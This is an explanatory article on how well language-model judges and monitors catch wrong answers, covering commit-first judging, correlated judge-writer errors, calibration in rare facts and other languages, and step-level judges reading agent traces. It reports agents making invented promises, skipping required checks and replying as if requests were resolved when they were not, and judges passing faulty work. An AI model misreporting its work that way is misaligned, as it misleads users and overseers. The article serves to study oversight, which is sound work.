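On a subset of 128 questions, Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the candidate answer when unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it instead had to write "My answer:" and a value before making any comparison, and could accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in a sample of this size. The judge could see the candidate answer both times, so hiding it was not essential. Llama-3.1-8B improved in the same way, with discrimination rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

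Zhou also hid the candidate completely and had Qwen3-4B attempt all 1,319 test problems. It solved 93%. It then compared its answers with the candidates and accepted 97% of the correct ones and about 1% of the wrong ones, both before and after the self-play training. When Zhou used these verdicts as the reward in a new training run, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reliable reward prevented the inflated pass rate, but the model's accuracy at mathematics hardly changed.

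These results come from favourable conditions. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and every answer was a whole number that a program could match exactly. More importantly, the writer's reasoning was suppressed, which made the judge far more capable than the model it was checking. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as the judge but only 21% as the writer. A deployed writer can usually reason too, so the judge may not have this advantage.

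Self-play also inflated the judge's pass rate less when the writer could reason. The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. With reasoning allowed, Qwen3-4B started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. Even at low accuracy, inflation does not always occur. It appeared in three of five runs in a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge.

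### What the judge's own errors do

Suppose that the candidate has no influence on the judge's answer and that the judge accepts only exact matches. A wrong candidate can then pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. Let *s* be the share of questions that the judge answers correctly, and let *m* be the chance that, when it is wrong, its answer is the same as the candidate's wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that it accepts is

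1 − *d* = (1 − *s*)*m* ≤ 1 − *s*.

The false acceptance rate is therefore at most the judge's own error rate on the questions that the writer got wrong. These questions are often harder than average, so the judge's overall error rate can understate this limit.

For a judge that solves 93% of problems, the limit is about 7%, and commit-first judging stayed well below it at 1.2%. The judge that Zhou told to recompute exceeded the limit by 65 percentage points, so its solutions cannot have been independent of the candidates. Zhou calculates that for an excess of Δ, at least 2Δ² nats of information must have passed from the candidate into the judge's answer. For this judge, the minimum is 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, assuming that it solved the problem and compared answers as instructed.

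The same rule causes false alarms. If a question has one correct answer, a correct candidate passes only when the judge is also correct, so the judge rejects a correct answer whenever it is wrong itself. Its false-alarm rate is *f* = 1 − *s*, with *s* now measured on the questions that the writer got right. If *s* is the same for both groups of questions,

*d* − *f* = *s* − (1 − *s*)*m*.

The table applies this to a judge that solves 93% of questions and one that solves 30%.

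| | Solves 93% | Solves 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 7% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted if the judge never repeats the writer's mistake (*m* = 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong answers accepted if it always does (*m* = 1) | 7% | 70% |
| Discrimination | 0.86 to 0.93 | −0.40 to 0.30 |

If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and neither judge ever repeats the writer's mistakes, both judges catch all 50. The stronger judge also flags about 67 correct answers, so 43% of its flags are right. The weaker one flags 665 correct answers, so 7% of its flags are right, compared with 5% for flagging answers at random.

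Yes-or-no questions are the worst case because they have only one wrong answer, so *m* is always 1. Discrimination is then 2*s* − 1, and a judge that is right half the time does no better than chance. Commit-first judging suits questions with many possible wrong answers, such as calculations.

### Testing the trade-off

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a looser version of the method, called *self-reference judging*, on 11 judges and 21 tasks. The judge answers the question in a separate call, then uses that answer as a reference when it assesses the candidate. It still gives the verdict itself, so it can accept a candidate that doesn't match its own answer.

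The comparison prompt told the judge to solve the question step by step and then grade. Under that prompt, the share of answers that judges marked correct exceeded the share that was actually correct by 11 to 22 points on average across three representative datasets. Judges often failed to use their own correct answers when grading. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, Lin and colleagues singled out the wrong candidates on questions that the judge had answered correctly. The judges' F1 scores on these, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.46 to 0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 when the judges had their own answers as references.

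Judges performed worse when their own answer was wrong, because they penalized candidates that differed from it. On MMLU Pro, answering first helped overall only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets. Krumdick and colleagues saw the same split between right and wrong answers when their judges used their own answers as references.

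Self-reference also makes it easier to choose a judge. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between whether a model could answer a question and whether it correctly judged a candidate answer to that question, controlling for whether the candidate was right. The correlation was weak under the ordinary prompt and rose by about 0.35 on average with self-reference. A team using self-reference can therefore pick the model that solves the most questions of the relevant kind, although it needs some questions with known answers to identify that model.

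Programming shows a similar threshold. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and let a judge choose among them. When the same model was the judge, the pass rate of the programs it chose exceeded their true success rate by 59 percentage points. Having the judge commit to its own solution first increased this gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

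Stronger models have the same problem on tasks they can't do. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of short Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Half of each program's score came from the judge and half from tests, and the programs with the best scores seeded the next batch. Hidden tests, which did not affect the scores, measured whether the programs were correct. On a task that involved merging overlapping intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. One of them merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch, and Opus quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving the program full marks.

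With commit-first judging, no program on this task scored highly and failed. On a second task, reading durations written as text, the number of high-scoring programs that failed rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus had committed to a faulty solution that accepted malformed input. In one run, the programs ended with the same hidden-test score as that solution.

Gozel suggests testing the judge in advance by having it solve sample tasks and running hidden tests on its solutions, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. Its success with commit-first judging on the interval task may have been partly luck, because another attempt could have committed it to a wrong solution. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it even with ordinary judging, so choosing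 by a general ranking of models would have led to the wrong judge here.

Gozel tested only four small tasks and is founding a company that assesses automated judges. Gozel's survey of judging software, which is easier to check than the test results, covered 24 ready-made judge configurations in eight popular packages. None used commit-first judging. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate answer in view, the approach that left false acceptance at 71.9% in Zhou's test.

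### When the judge repeats the writer's mistake

The limit on false acceptance helps little when the judge fails on the same questions as the writer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models that answered questions about medical images and then checked their own answers. Ordinary checking accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. When the models answered again without seeing the candidate answer, false acceptance averaged 83% to 95%, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% for ordinary checking.

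Among 1,503 wrong answers examined more closely, the second attempt was correct for only 8.3%, and for 75.7% it repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In the notation above, *s* was about 0.08 and *m* about 0.83. The model had misread the image twice. Anchoring could not have caused the errors on the second attempt, because the model had not seen its first answer. Unlike Zhou's writer, these models had no handicap that the judge lacked, so this is the more realistic test of a model checking itself.

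A judge from another developer may make different mistakes from the model being judged. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Models also accepted more of each other's errors when their solutions were more similar. A team choosing a judge that answers first should therefore look for one that can solve the questions and differs from the model being judged, though recent models make correlated errors, which limits how different the judge can be.

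Jin and colleagues got better results by using a second answer to decide what to check. If the candidate places a finding in the left lung and the second answer places it in the right, the model checks which side the finding is on. A fresh call receives the image and that question, but neither answer, and returns an observation. The model then matches the observation to one of the two answers without being told which was the candidate. This reduced false acceptance to 39.5%, from 58.9% with the best existing method they tested. Balanced accuracy rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, a discrimination of about 0.22, so most of the difficulty of reading the images remained.

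### When many answers are acceptable

Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so comparing an answer with the judge's committed answer often requires a more flexible method. A language model can compare short answers well. Jin and colleagues used one to decide whether medical answers meant the same as the reference answers, and it agreed with an expert on 98 of 100. However, Lee and colleagues found that judges often ignore a reference that contradicts the answer they would give themselves, and suggest training judges on such conflicts. In commit-first judging, this is a risk mainly when one model produces the committed answer and a different model compares it with the answer being judged.

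Two correct programs seldom have the same text. Zhou had the judge first commit to a sketch of an algorithm or, in a control, to a complete program. The 8-billion-parameter judge did about equally well with both. A team can also run the judge's program and the candidate program on the same inputs and compare the results.

Comparing an output with a single answer fails for tasks such as summarizing, where good answers can have different content. The judge's own summary would probably mislead it in the same way as the reference summaries that Kumar and colleagues added to the news articles.

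A long answer can instead be split into questions that each have one answer. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes factual questions about its first reply, answers them in separate contexts, and then revises the reply. The model commits to each of these answers, but it can still repeat a false belief. For open-ended work, Zhou proposes that the judge commit to grading criteria or tests before it reads the candidate answer, but has not tried this. Criteria would stop the judge from adjusting its standards to suit the answer. But the judge would still have to decide whether the answer met them, so its error rate in answering questions itself would no longer limit how many wrong answers it accepts.

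## Rare facts, small languages and specialist fields

A judge that answers the question first is limited by the accuracy of its own answers. Most tests of detectors use questions that models answer fairly well, such as school mathematics and English trivia. A detector can do worse on less familiar material if the model lacks the facts or handles the language poorly, or if experts disagree about the correct answer.

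Unfamiliar material can make errors both more frequent and harder to detect. More frequent errors alone can make a service much less reliable for users, even if each error is as easy to detect as before. The example detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If those rates stay the same but the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 50%, the share of wrong answers among those it doesn't flag rises from about 1% to 18%.

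Calibration error reflects both how often a model makes errors and how hard those errors are to detect. If an overconfident model makes more errors at the same stated confidence, its calibration error grows, even if its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones just as well. AUROC does not depend directly on how common errors are, so it is a better guide to whether they have become harder to detect.

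### Facts that few documents contain

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested four models as recommenders. Each model was given 30 items from a user's history, suggested ten more and stated its confidence. A suggestion counted as an error if it was not in the catalogue. The models' training data probably contained much less about toys sold on Amazon than about films, because films are widely discussed online and many of the toys appear on few pages outside online shops.

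Ravikumar checked the suggestions using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an informed judge. It saw each suggested title with eight similar catalogue entries and picked the matching one, if any. A person checked 201 of the suggestions in the same way. The last two columns below compare the judge with that person, using counts calculated from the published rates.

| Catalogue | Suggestions that did not exist, by model | Non-existent items the judge caught | Real items the judge rejected |
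|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.6% to 2.7% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 40 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 11.6% to 38.7% | 28 of 28 | 6 of 52 |
| Amazon (toys and games) | 49.3% to 61.0% | 33 of 41 | 9 of 37 |

On the toys, errors were more frequent and harder to detect. The judge was given the catalogue entries, so it did not have to rely on recall. Its mistakes were mostly on products that come in numbered or sized variants, where real and invented products looked alike. Its 8 false acceptances and 9 false alarms nearly cancelled out, so its estimate of the overall error rate was still accurate. A common text-matching rule did far worse, placing 93.8% of the Amazon suggestions in the catalogue when the person found only about half of them there.

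The models' confidence was little help in detecting nonexistent suggestions in any of the catalogues. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of suggestions that existed ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. Ravikumar tried discarding the suggestions with the lowest confidence in 48 settings, but this never lowered the nonexistent share by more than 1.65 percentage points.

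Within the Amazon catalogue, Ravikumar also compared users by the popularity of a product they had chosen but the models had not seen. The share of Mistral Large's suggestions that existed fell from 52.1% for users with more popular products to 28.2% for users with less popular ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Stated confidence barely changed, as the published calibration errors imply averages of about 86% and 87% for Mistral in the two groups, and 74% and 75% for Claude. The comparison measures rarity only indirectly, because it uses the popularity of the user's product rather than that of the suggested products. Errors were more frequent among users with less popular products, but confidence was a poor way to find errors in both groups.

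One possible reason, which Ravikumar suggests, is that a model asked for its confidence rates how good the recommendation is, not whether the item exists. A prompt that referred to the catalogue cut the share of nonexistent items among Llama-3.3-70B's Yelp suggestions from 12.9% to 1.5%, but mainly by changing what the model suggested. The same prompt lowered Claude's confidence from 67.2% to 53.0% while making its suggestions more accurate, so its calibration got worse.

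A model that lacks a fact may also invent one and be confident in it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) had two people classify 200 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 84% before the model answered and 76% afterwards. Confidence was lower when the model hedged or plainly lacked the information, and lowest when its reasoning was wrong. A threshold on confidence would therefore miss invented facts more often than faulty reasoning.

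### Popular and obscure code

Popular software libraries probably appear more often in training data than obscure ones, so code offers another way to test the effect of rarity. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked three open models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories, ranging from standard libraries such as pandas to projects with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars. The models worked as agents that could list folders and open files. The paper, *AgentLTL*, describes a system that checks agents' recorded steps against fixed rules.

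The paper contradicts itself about how a repository's popularity affects accuracy. According to the main text, the share of correct answers fell from 52.0% to 24.0% as repositories became less popular, which would fit the idea that models remember less about obscure code. A table in the appendix reverses the figures, with 52.0% for the least popular repositories and 24.0% for the most popular, and the accompanying text attributes this to large libraries having more places to search.

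Judging by the run counts, the table's labels may be reversed. Each repository accounts for 60 runs per prompt, so the rows of 300, 240 and 420 runs correspond to 5, 4 and 7 repositories. The paper lists 5 popular repositories, 3 in the middle and 8 obscure ones, so the row labelled least popular has the number of runs expected for the most popular group. The match is not exact, however. The popular repositories also tend to be larger, so even a corrected table would not isolate the effect of familiarity.

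Both versions measure how often the agents were right, so neither shows that errors are harder to detect in obscure code. Elkoussy and Perez ran a blind judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but did not report its results by popularity. In their comparison of methods, they write that a judge's recall "degrades with unfamiliarity" but give no figures.

The judge's results did vary with the model that wrote the answers. With the ordinary prompt, 49.7% of all answers from the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, were correct, as were 87.5% of those the judge accepted. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 10.9% and 11.5%, so the judge's approval carried almost no information about correctness. The obscurity of the code cannot explain the difference, because both models answered the same questions about the same repositories.

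### Knowing a fact in one language only

A model can answer a question correctly in English and get it wrong in another language. When asked for the capital of Irion County, a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. The example comes from *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The questions covered capitals, countries and official languages. There were also multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities, in every language except Urdu.

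Datta and colleagues compared three detectors: a probe on the model's activations, semantic entropy, and SelfCheckGPT, which measures how closely an answer matches other answers sampled for the same question. The models' accuracy fell sharply in languages with less training data, but the detectors' AUROC often fell several times less and in some cases was higher than in English. The probe did best, but a probe trained only on English answers worked poorly in other languages, so a team would still need labelled answers in the language it wanted to check.

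Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the test itself. On average, about 90% of the sampled translations were correct. Factual answers were marked correct only if they contained the reference answer, so a correct name with an unexpected spelling could count as an error. This rule matched human judgments in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a larger effect. It tested eight families of open models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. On a test in 15 languages, LLaMA3's calibration error was 4.6 points in English and averaged 23.1 points in the other languages. Its accuracy fell from 61.2% to 41.5%, but its confidence fell too far, so it was underconfident outside English. Aya, a model built for many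 languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English.

Kale found that translating questions into Marathi, a language of western India, had little effect on how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave confidence estimates before and after answering 1,650 questions on trivia, mathematics and logic. Translation changed their calibration error by −0.016 to +0.051, depending on the model, the subject and whether the estimate came before or after the answer.

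| | Zhou and colleagues | Datta and colleagues | Kale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight open families, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Four open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Signal | Probability of the chosen option | Probe and two sampling methods | Confidence stated in words |
| Main measure | Calibration error, plus AUROC | AUROC | Calibration error, plus AUROC |
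| Change outside English | Calibration worse in seven families, AUROC lower in all eight | AUROC fell much less than accuracy | Calibration changed little after translation |

Part of the difference comes from what is measured. On average, LLaMA3's confidence was closer to its accuracy in Yoruba than in German, but it was less useful for finding errors. The model's calibration error in Yoruba was only 8.2 points, the lowest after English, although it answered just 27.4% of the four-option questions correctly and its AUROC was 0.580. In German, its calibration error was 25.8 points and its AUROC was 0.654.

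This can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC also fell outside English for every model family that Zhou and colleagues tested. The average drop ranged from 0.06 for Aya to 0.16 for LLaMA3, whose AUROC went from 0.804 to 0.641. LLaMA3's accuracy fell by about 20 points, close to its drop in AUROC, so detection held up much less well than it did for Datta and colleagues.

The choice of signal probably matters too. The probability of an answer comes from the same calculation in every language, whereas Datta and colleagues got good results from probes trained on labelled answers in the language being tested. The network may contain signs of an error that its final probabilities reflect poorly. In support of this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the probability of the chosen answer from earlier layers and found that, for most languages other than English, a layer shortly before the last gave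 better-calibrated confidence than the last.

Models trained on more languages also had smaller gaps. The difference in calibration error between English and the other languages was 18.5 points for LLaMA3, 5.5 for Qwen2.5, whose training data covered 29 languages, and 1.6 for Qwen3, whose data covered 119. The two commercial models in Kale's experiment may also have been trained on many languages. GPT-5.4's stated confidence also had little room to get worse, since it was weak even on English trivia, with an AUROC of 0.567 before answering and 0.606 afterwards.

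### Local questions in Marathi

Translating a trivia question doesn't change the fact it tests. To test local knowledge, Kale had three native speakers write 201 questions based on Marathi news reports. One asks where in the city of Nashik a national tribunal halted tree felling in 2022. Native speakers marked the answers against the original reports.

| Model and time of estimate | Calibration error, English trivia → local questions | AUROC, English trivia → local questions |
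|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 → 0.421 | 0.567 → 0.521 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 → 0.287 | 0.606 → 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 → 0.378 | 0.656 → 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 → 0.255 | 0.703 → 0.616 |

Calibration became much worse on the local questions, but AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.10. The English AUROC figures alone have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so GPT-5.4's small falls could be due to chance. Most likely, both models made more errors without becoming correspondingly less confident, and Claude's errors also became somewhat harder to detect. Kale warns that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways, so local knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

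Answering before estimating confidence reduced calibration error on the local questions by 0.13 for GPT-5.4 and 0.12 for Claude, but did not noticeably improve calibration for either model on English trivia. Attempting an answer may reveal gaps in a model's knowledge of obscure facts that reading the question alone does not. This would be a reason to let a system attempt an answer before deciding whether to search for one.

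### Exams where the judge has the official answer

Specialist questions are not always hard for a judge to grade. Claude Opus 5.5 graded answers about solar cells almost perfectly when it had the computed result, and GPT-4o did much better on the finance questions with an expert's answer than without one. Experts could calculate or agree on the answers in both tests, but grading a legal essay also requires deciding how good an argument is.

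*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B, a Polish model, did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions. None passed the written part, in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment. Language models also graded the exam using reference answers, and their scores often differed from the official committee's.

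Part of such a gap could be ordinary disagreement between examiners, which a comparison with one committee does not reveal. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) measured that disagreement in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers, each scored out of 10. All of them had the question and the official answer and grading rules, so the models were not blind judges.

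Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance and works for any number of raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading models. On the ten answers to two of the questions, both groups scored 0.75. The whole difference came from the five answers to the remaining question, and mainly from these three:

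| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Each candidate reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but did not cite the section of the law that is decisive in the official answer. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but the rules don't specify which range applies when the decisive section is missing. Examiner A graded strictly, while B and C graded leniently.

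The three models named the missing section in all nine explanations and differed from examiner A only in how heavily they penalized the omission. Of all 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average of 5 or more, including large and small models from many developers. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, averaging 2.3, but it was inconsistent and gave one of the answers 5.5.

A panel of these models would therefore look very reliable on the answers that divided the examiners, and its agreement would hide that the rules allow another reading. Choosing the judge that agrees best with the average examiner would not help, because that average favours the majority view. The evidence for this pattern is limited to three answers, and only one examiner read the rules strictly. With only 15 answers overall, the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

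Judges given the official answer also had less need to be good at law. Eight of the models had taken the exam, and the examiners who graded them did not know that any candidate was a model. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8. As judges, they gave the three disputed answers similar average scores, 6.0 and 6.5. A judge's own error rate limits how well it can grade when it has to answer the question first, but this limit does not apply in the same way when someone else supplies the answer.

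### Judging research proposals

Some expert work has no official answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' preferences between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored several proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

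The researchers disagreed a great deal at first, with estimated agreement of 53%. After discussion it rose to 68%, counting only the revised scores they were highly confident in. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%.

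They calculated that figure by taking a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checking whether the same proposal came out ahead. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals for which another researcher had scored both. The labels are expert preferences, and nobody carried out the research to see which proposals were better. The labels also cover the clearest cases, so agreement on ordinary pairs of proposals would probably be lower.

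Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

The 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably. Random guessing would often score 5 points above or below 50%, and Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty for each model at about 10 points either way. Still, the results show no sign that general progress has made models better at this kind of judgment.

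Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, but on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on same-question pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. Such a consistent bias would be easier to correct than random guessing, but 18 pairs are too few to establish it.

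## Checking the steps: judges and fixed rules that read the trace

When an agent carries out a task, the system around it can keep a trace of its reasoning and tool use as well as its final reply. This leaves more to check than in judging research proposals, where the judge has only the proposals to read.

Some faults appear only in the trace. Suppose a shop requires its agent to confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it, and two customers each ask for an 80-euro refund. The agent confirms that the first order is eligible, pays, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. It pays the second customer without checking and sends the same reply. Both orders were eligible, so both refunds were correct, but an agent that skips the check will eventually refund an order that isn't eligible. Even a very capable judge cannot distinguish the two cases if it is given only the requests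 and replies.

### Pairing each fault with a clean run

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much seeing the steps helps a judge. It used a simulated support desk with six kinds of refund request, including requests for expired orders and for orders that belonged to someone else. A script handled each request correctly in six steps. It verified the customer, looked up the order, read the refund policy, checked eligibility, paid the refund or passed the case to a person, and replied. A program then changed one step of a correct run and replayed the edited calls, so every tool response came from the simulation. Because the program made the change, Mohammadi knew which runs were faulty and where the fault was without human labelling.

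The test set had 400 runs: 100 clean ones and 50 with each of six faults. Four of the faults did not change the reply. Two judges used the same open model, Qwen2.5-14B. The *reply judge* saw the request and the reply and decided whether the reply resolved the case. The *step judge* saw the whole trace and checked each step against the written procedure.

The reply judge caught 61% of the faults and flagged 33% of the clean runs. The difference between these rates, its discrimination, is 0.28, but this overstates what the judge could detect because its flags depended on the kind of case. It flagged the clean replies in 23 of the 34 cases where a refund was due and in 10 of the 16 where the customer had already received one, but in none of the other 50. Two of the faults, skipping the check before a refund and refunding the wrong amount, can occur only where a refund is due, so the judge caught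 about three-quarters of them. It caught about a third of two other faults that occurred in every kind of case. None of these four faults changed the reply, so the judge had no evidence of them.

*Paired discrimination* removes this effect by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

Δ = (*b* − *c*)/*n*,

where *b* is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, *c* is the number in which it flags only the clean run, and *n* is the number of pairs. Of the 300 faulty runs, 251 had a clean partner that the judges had also assessed. The reply judge flagged only the faulty run in 43 of these pairs and only the clean run in 2, so Δ was 41/251, or 0.163. On the four faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was exactly zero.

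The reply judge's detection rate was also unstable. When Mohammadi later ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, detection rates on the four reply-preserving faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at zero. The judge had no ability to detect these faults in either run, but a team that tracked only the detection rate would have thought it had become much worse at detecting them.

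### What the step judge caught

The table gives detection rates, with paired discrimination in brackets. The last column shows how eight fixed rules did on the same traces.

| Fault | Reply changed? | Reply judge | Step judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) | 0% (0.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) |
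| Pays without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) | 100% (1.00) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) | 0% (0.00) |
| All faults | | 61% (0.16) | 86% (0.83) | 67% (0.60) |
| Clean runs flagged | | 33% | 0% | 0% |

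The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. That uncertainty matters when faults are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty and the false-alarm rate were 3.6%, only 55% of the step judge's flags would be right. For the reply judge, 9% of flags would be right if 5% of runs were faulty.

The two judges differed in their instructions as well as their evidence, so Mohammadi also tried the other two combinations. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply could not detect the reply-preserving faults (Δ = −0.01). A judge shown every step but told to assess only the reply reached 0.69, compared with 1.00 when told to check each step. With the reply-only instructions, it caught every refund that lacked a check or had the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The judge had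 to see the steps to detect any of these faults, and it had to be told to check each step before it consistently treated the less consequential ones as faults.

### Promises that nothing in the trace supports

The step judge did worst on invented promises. In one run, the agent ended its reply by telling the customer that it had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, although no tool response mentioned a subscription. The judge had been instructed that a reply may assert only what the tool responses support, but it checked all six steps, found no problems and passed the run with 92% confidence.

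The program drew its promises from four fixed sentences. The judge flagged the one about a 10-euro apology voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once across 42 runs. With only four wordings, the overall rate of 18% could easily be different for other promises. By a keyword count, 39 of the judge's 41 explanations for missed promises discussed the reply containing the promise, and 11 mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. A separate check of the reply against the trace might do better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

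Taking a majority vote of three runs of the step judge did not help and took three times as long. The vote missed 42 promises, and none of the three runs had voted against 32 of them, so the errors were too consistent for voting to correct.

A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, could not tell faulty runs from clean ones when used as a step judge with the same prompt. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, which gave it a detection rate of 99% and a Δ of −0.01. It still named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it could apparently often find the fault when there was one.

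A program produced all these faults by breaking one rule at a time. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests itself, and labelled the runs with the fixed rules and a check of the outcome. The rules and the check marked 13 runs as faulty, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step judge caught 6 of the 13 and flagged 4 of the other 47 runs, while the reply judge caught 11 and flagged 18. The step judge therefore kept its advantage only on false alarms. In the 7 cases it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as if the request had been resolved, a fault that the program never produced.

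These rates are rough because they are based on only 13 faulty runs. The labels are also incomplete, since the rules cannot detect a pointless tool call or an invented promise. The step judge's 4 apparent false alarms were all on runs in which the agent repeated a call, and some of these may have been real faults.

### Medical orders and the agent's own reasoning

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the paired method to agents that read patient records and place orders in a simulated hospital system. The experiment started with 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty ones from them, each with a single error such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a missing laboratory check. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged the runs with increasing amounts of evidence. The table gives their average results when they were told to examine each step.

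| Evidence given to the judge | Δ, fault leaves the answer unchanged | Δ, fault changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the task and the answer could not detect even the faults that changed the answer. A report that a patient's potassium is 3.1 looks no more suspicious than a report that it is 4.1. Showing judges the record system's responses, which contained the true value, raised Δ for misreported values by 0.64. Similarly, in the tests where judges saw source documents, the evidence helped when it settled the question.

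Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made misreported values harder to detect, lowering Δ for them by 0.18, to 0.45. Ghafouri did not isolate the cause. The reasoning may have presented the wrong value as an established fact, which would make it look like further support for the answer. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 explanations in which a judge had called a run safe, and 9 of them noted that the reported value conflicted with the record.

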